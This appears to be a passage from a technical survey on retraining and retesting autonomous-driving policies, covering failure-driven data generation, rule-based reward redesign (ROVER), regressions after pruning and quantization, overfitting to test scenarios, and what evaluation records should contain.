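A policy that purely imitates other drivers has no reward, so engineers have to check whether the drivers in its training data complied. In *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*, Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023) sorted runs at a CARLA junction into eight possible outcomes, according to whether the vehicle collided, halted or braked abruptly. They then collected extra demonstrations where the policy's outcomes differed most from the expert's. In 20 test cases, the expert braked abruptly and crashed without coming to a halt. The policy reproduced that outcome in 45% of them, while policies trained with three simpler ways of choosing data never did. The targeted data therefore helped the policy copy the expert more faithfully, as the researchers intended,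 but the policy also copied some of the expert's crashes.

Recent methods automatically generate new training data from a model's failures. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses one program to analyse failed cases and another to generate matching video, then fine-tunes the policy on the old and new data together. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead inserts road users into reconstructed real scenes, and tests the policy after every training round to decide which scenes to generate next.

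Two failures with the same label can have different causes. A vehicle may hit another car because it detected the car late or because it misjudged who had right of way, and each cause needs different training. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe how a failure happened, based on the trace and the scenario, and then to propose variants with different weather, routes or road users that should fail in the same way. After an update, developers can rerun the original scenario and its variants to check whether they have removed the cause or only fixed one scenario.

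The researchers ran the variants in CARLA and checked the results by hand. The share of variants that clearly kept the original cause was 6.7 percentage points higher with their method than with a language model that lacked this description, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When borderline cases were included, the difference was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). The description seems to help somewhat, but a person still has to confirm the cause.

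### ROVER: from rule scores to a new reward

*ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) divides the work between a regulator and a designer. The regulator writes safety rules in STL and observes runs of the policy without access to its code or weights. For each rule, the regulator calculates the satisfaction margin of every run and sends the designer the average margin, the worst margin, and the average margin of the failed runs. The regulator also sends a safety score, which gives more weight to more important rules, and a recommendation. The recommendation is to improve the policy if all three margins are strongly negative, and to study rare cases if the worst margin is far below the average for failed runs.

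In the first of two tests, a policy drove a kart in the video game Mario Kart. In the second, a policy steered a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to random targets among obstacles. Neither test involved road traffic. After the initial evaluation, the designers raised the racing policy's penalties for speeding and for leaving the track. For the robot, they penalised abrupt changes in turning and raised the penalty for being close to obstacles. The table shows the simulated results before and after retraining.

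| Rule | Runs that comply | Average margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 time steps | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: don't accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 time steps | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
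| Robot: reach the target within 800 time steps | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| Robot: leave the area near an obstacle within 50 time steps | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

Compliance rose for all six rules, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report an average of 43.8, which is correct only if compliance with the sharp-turn rule rose by 53 points, the figure given in one caption, rather than the 27 points in their table. They also report a 27% improvement for the real robot, but that figure matches the simulation result. In the real-world trial, the retrained robot took a visibly smoother path, though it turned more often than in simulation.

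The worst margin improved for only three rules, and for one of those by 0.01. For the rule on accelerating in turns, the average margin of failed runs worsened from −1.56 to −2.13, probably because retraining removed the mild breaches and left the severe ones.

The recommendations can also miss a rare, severe failure. After retraining, one run in 100 broke the track rule, with a margin of −19. When only one run fails, the worst margin equals the average margin of the failed runs, so the regulator's criterion for rare, severe failures doesn't detect it. Reporting the number of failed runs alongside the worst margin would reveal it.

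It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback. The robot's first policy was undertrained, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes, which might have helped even with the old reward. The researchers would have needed to train a third policy for equally long with the old reward to find out. They also trained and retested the racing policy on the same fixed track, so the gain from 8% to 99% is evidence of compliance on that track but not of robustness. The new reward formula no longer includes lap time, and the researchers published no lap times, so any loss in task performance is unknown.

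### Why every scenario has to be rerun

A learned policy has no separate rule for each behaviour, so retraining it to handle cut-ins better can also change how the vehicle behaves at a stop sign.

The study of compressed policies by Irfan and colleagues shows this. They first pruned their small policy, removing the units that seemed to contribute least, which cut its parameters by 92%, to 6,210. They then trained the pruned network to imitate the original, using either situations from the hardest of the five tasks or a balanced set of 62,176 situations from all five. Finally, they stored the network's numbers less precisely.

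| Version | Lane following, small loop | Lane following, large loop | Crossing pedestrians | Stop sign | Stop sign and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pruned, retrained on the hardest task | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pruned, retrained on all five tasks | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Retrained on all five, then converted to 8 bits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
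| Retrained on all five, then converted to 16 bits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Original, converted to 8 bits without pruning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The policy retrained on the hardest task completed all 16 runs with a stop sign but none of the 24 runs without one. It couldn't follow its lane on the large loop, although the hardest task takes place on that loop. A tester who reran only the difficult scenarios would have approved it. Converting the network to 8 bits did not harm the original version but did harm the pruned one, so a change that was safe for one version needs to be tested again on the next.

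Irfan and colleagues' pass rule is useful for any retest because it combines fixed limits with a comparison to the original policy. Each measured quantity has to meet its limit, and it may not be worse than the original policy's result on the same seeds by more than a set amount. If the limit is 95% compliance and retraining lowers compliance from 99% to 96%, the new version meets the limit but still fails if the allowed drop is less than three percentage points.

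Larger policies can also lose abilities. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that too many rounds of reinforcement learning lowered the success rate of its vision-language policy from 55.1% to 45.1%, and attributes the drop to forgetting. *ScenePilot* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on dangerous scenarios for too long may teach a policy simply to stop.

Such training doesn't always harm ordinary driving, but developers can't know in advance whether it will. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a policy trained on the paper's dangerous scenarios completed 77% of the route in normal recorded traffic, compared with 67% for a policy trained with an older generator.

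An average score may not reveal new failures caused by retraining. *Lao Siji* reports four training changes that made no clear difference to the average, but each added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the policy scored zero and was at fault. Training longer on recorded driving added the most such scenes, although it also brought the policy's planned paths closer to the recorded ones than any other change in its group of experiments.

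Testers should compare the old and retrained models scenario by scenario. Suppose the old model fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and the retrained one fixes 40 of those failures but fails 20 scenarios that the old one passed. Compliance rises from 95% to 97%, but the developers have 20 new failures to investigate. Some may be due to random variation between runs, which testers can check by repeating the scenarios with several random seeds.

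A full rerun in simulation mainly takes computing time. Track and road tests are more expensive, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that retraining can also undermine earlier evidence that the simulator matches reality. For example, a new policy may brake harder than the old one, in a range where nobody has checked the simulated tyres. The survey leaves open whether targeted physical retests are enough, and proposes experiments to measure how many changed verdicts they would miss.

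### Overfitting to the database

If developers keep training a policy on the same scenarios they use to test it, its measured compliance rises even if it learns only those scenarios. Suppose one version passes 80% of the training scenarios and 79% of similar scenarios the developers have never used. If the next version passes 97% and 81%, most of the apparent improvement is overfitting.

*Fail2Drive* gives evidence of this on a larger scale. It points out that CARLA benchmarks typically reuse the scenarios on which policies were trained. On its altered routes, seven learned policies lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate. Their ranking also changed. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions, was best on the familiar routes with 85.0%, but fell to 58.0% on the altered ones. TransFuser++ fell from 78.5% to 61.1% and so moved ahead of PlanT 2.0.

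Some policies had learned to respond to particular objects rather than to the situation. When the testers removed the traffic cones from roadworks but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. A rule-based driver that the developers had extended for these scenarios completed 95.3% of all the altered routes, which shows that nearly all of them were drivable.

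Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic tested how well policies trained on one kind of scenario perform in others. Their *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) describes SAD-RL, a system in which a learned policy chooses manoeuvres such as braking or changing lane, and conventional software carries them out. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in motorway scenarios. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a braking car.

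| Policy | Recorded traffic | Car ahead brakes | Cut-in | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its speed and lane | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, chooses at random | 64% | 53% | 46% | 24.5% |
| Trained on braking cars | 70% | 95.5% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| Trained on recorded traffic | 88% | 52% | 61.5% | 16% |
| Trained on all three dangerous types | 70% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 54% |
| Trained on all three, including easy cases, and recorded traffic | 82% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

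The policy trained on braking cars reached its goal in 95.5% of 200 new scenarios of the same type, so it hadn't just memorised individual scenarios. But it reached its goal in only 57.5% of the cut-ins, not much better than random choice. The policy trained on recorded traffic did worse than random choice in the cut-outs.

The test on recorded traffic is almost uninformative because a policy that never reacts to anything gets the best result. Mixed training did best overall, but it still failed 30% of the cut-ins. Abdelhamid and colleagues measured whether the vehicle reached its goal, not whether it obeyed rules on the way, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths, so the results are better evidence about generalisation than about safety.

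### Fresh samples, held-back scenarios and rotation

The simplest protection is to draw new parameter values for every evaluation. A policy that has memorised a cut-in with a 24-metre gap then has to handle gaps of 19 or 31 metres. However, new values alone can miss weaknesses in other types of scenario. In SAD-RL, new braking scenarios would have confirmed the specialist's 95.5% without revealing its weakness in cut-ins.

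To detect that weakness, testers have to keep whole types of scenario and whole places out of training. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that the planner did much worse when its developers left the validation town out of the training data. A random split of a database wouldn't reveal this dependence on familiar places, because clips from the same junction would end up in both the training and test sets.

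*Fail2Drive* forbids training on its routes, scenario definitions or objects. But its files are public, so the rule depends on developers' honesty. An independent tester with unpublished scenarios could better prevent such training. A model trained on related dangers still needs such a test. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a policy further on dangerous situations it had caused, but the policy still failed in scenarios with unfamiliar objects, such as a wall across the road that, in most versions, shows a picture of a road.

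Held-back scenarios also lose their value with repeated use, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all have a true compliance of 90%, and a developer tests each in 100 independent runs. The best result will be about 95% on average, by chance alone. A developer who releases that version and reports its result overstates its compliance by about five percentage points. *ScenePilot* tests its fine-tuned policy every 50 training rounds and reports the best version, which carries the same risk unless the final score comes from a separate set of scenarios.

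Testers can limit this by keeping one fixed set of scenarios for comparing versions and regularly replacing another set. Once developers have trained on a held-back scenario that the model failed, it belongs with the training scenarios, and testers need to replace it. They should still rerun the old scenario to check that the failure doesn't return, but a pass is no longer evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar situations.

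### What the record has to contain

To compare two evaluations, testers need to know everything that differed between them.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Policy | The exact weights, their numerical precision, and the scenarios used in training |
| Scenarios | Every parameter value, the perturbations, and the database search that selected the set |
| Requirements | Formulas, thresholds, time windows, and the method of combining runs |
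| Simulator | Version, step length, and models of the vehicle, sensors and traffic |
| Computing | Random seeds, software libraries and processor type |
| Results | The full traces, including the runs that crashed or timed out |

Computing details can change the policy itself. Irfan and colleagues found that some processors silently convert 16-bit numbers back to 32 bits, so they first checked that their 16-bit policy ran in 16 bits. *RoG-DAgger* lists its CARLA version, software libraries and graphics card model, which gives anyone repeating the test a good starting point.

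The old policy's weights are as important to keep as its scores, because testers have to run the old policy again if the simulator changes. Rescoring the stored traces isn't enough. Suppose the old policy complied in 90% of runs in the old simulator, and the retrained policy complies in 94% of runs in the new one. If the old policy complies in 96% of runs in the new simulator, the retrained policy is less compliant than the old one, even though the recorded score rose from 90% to 94%.
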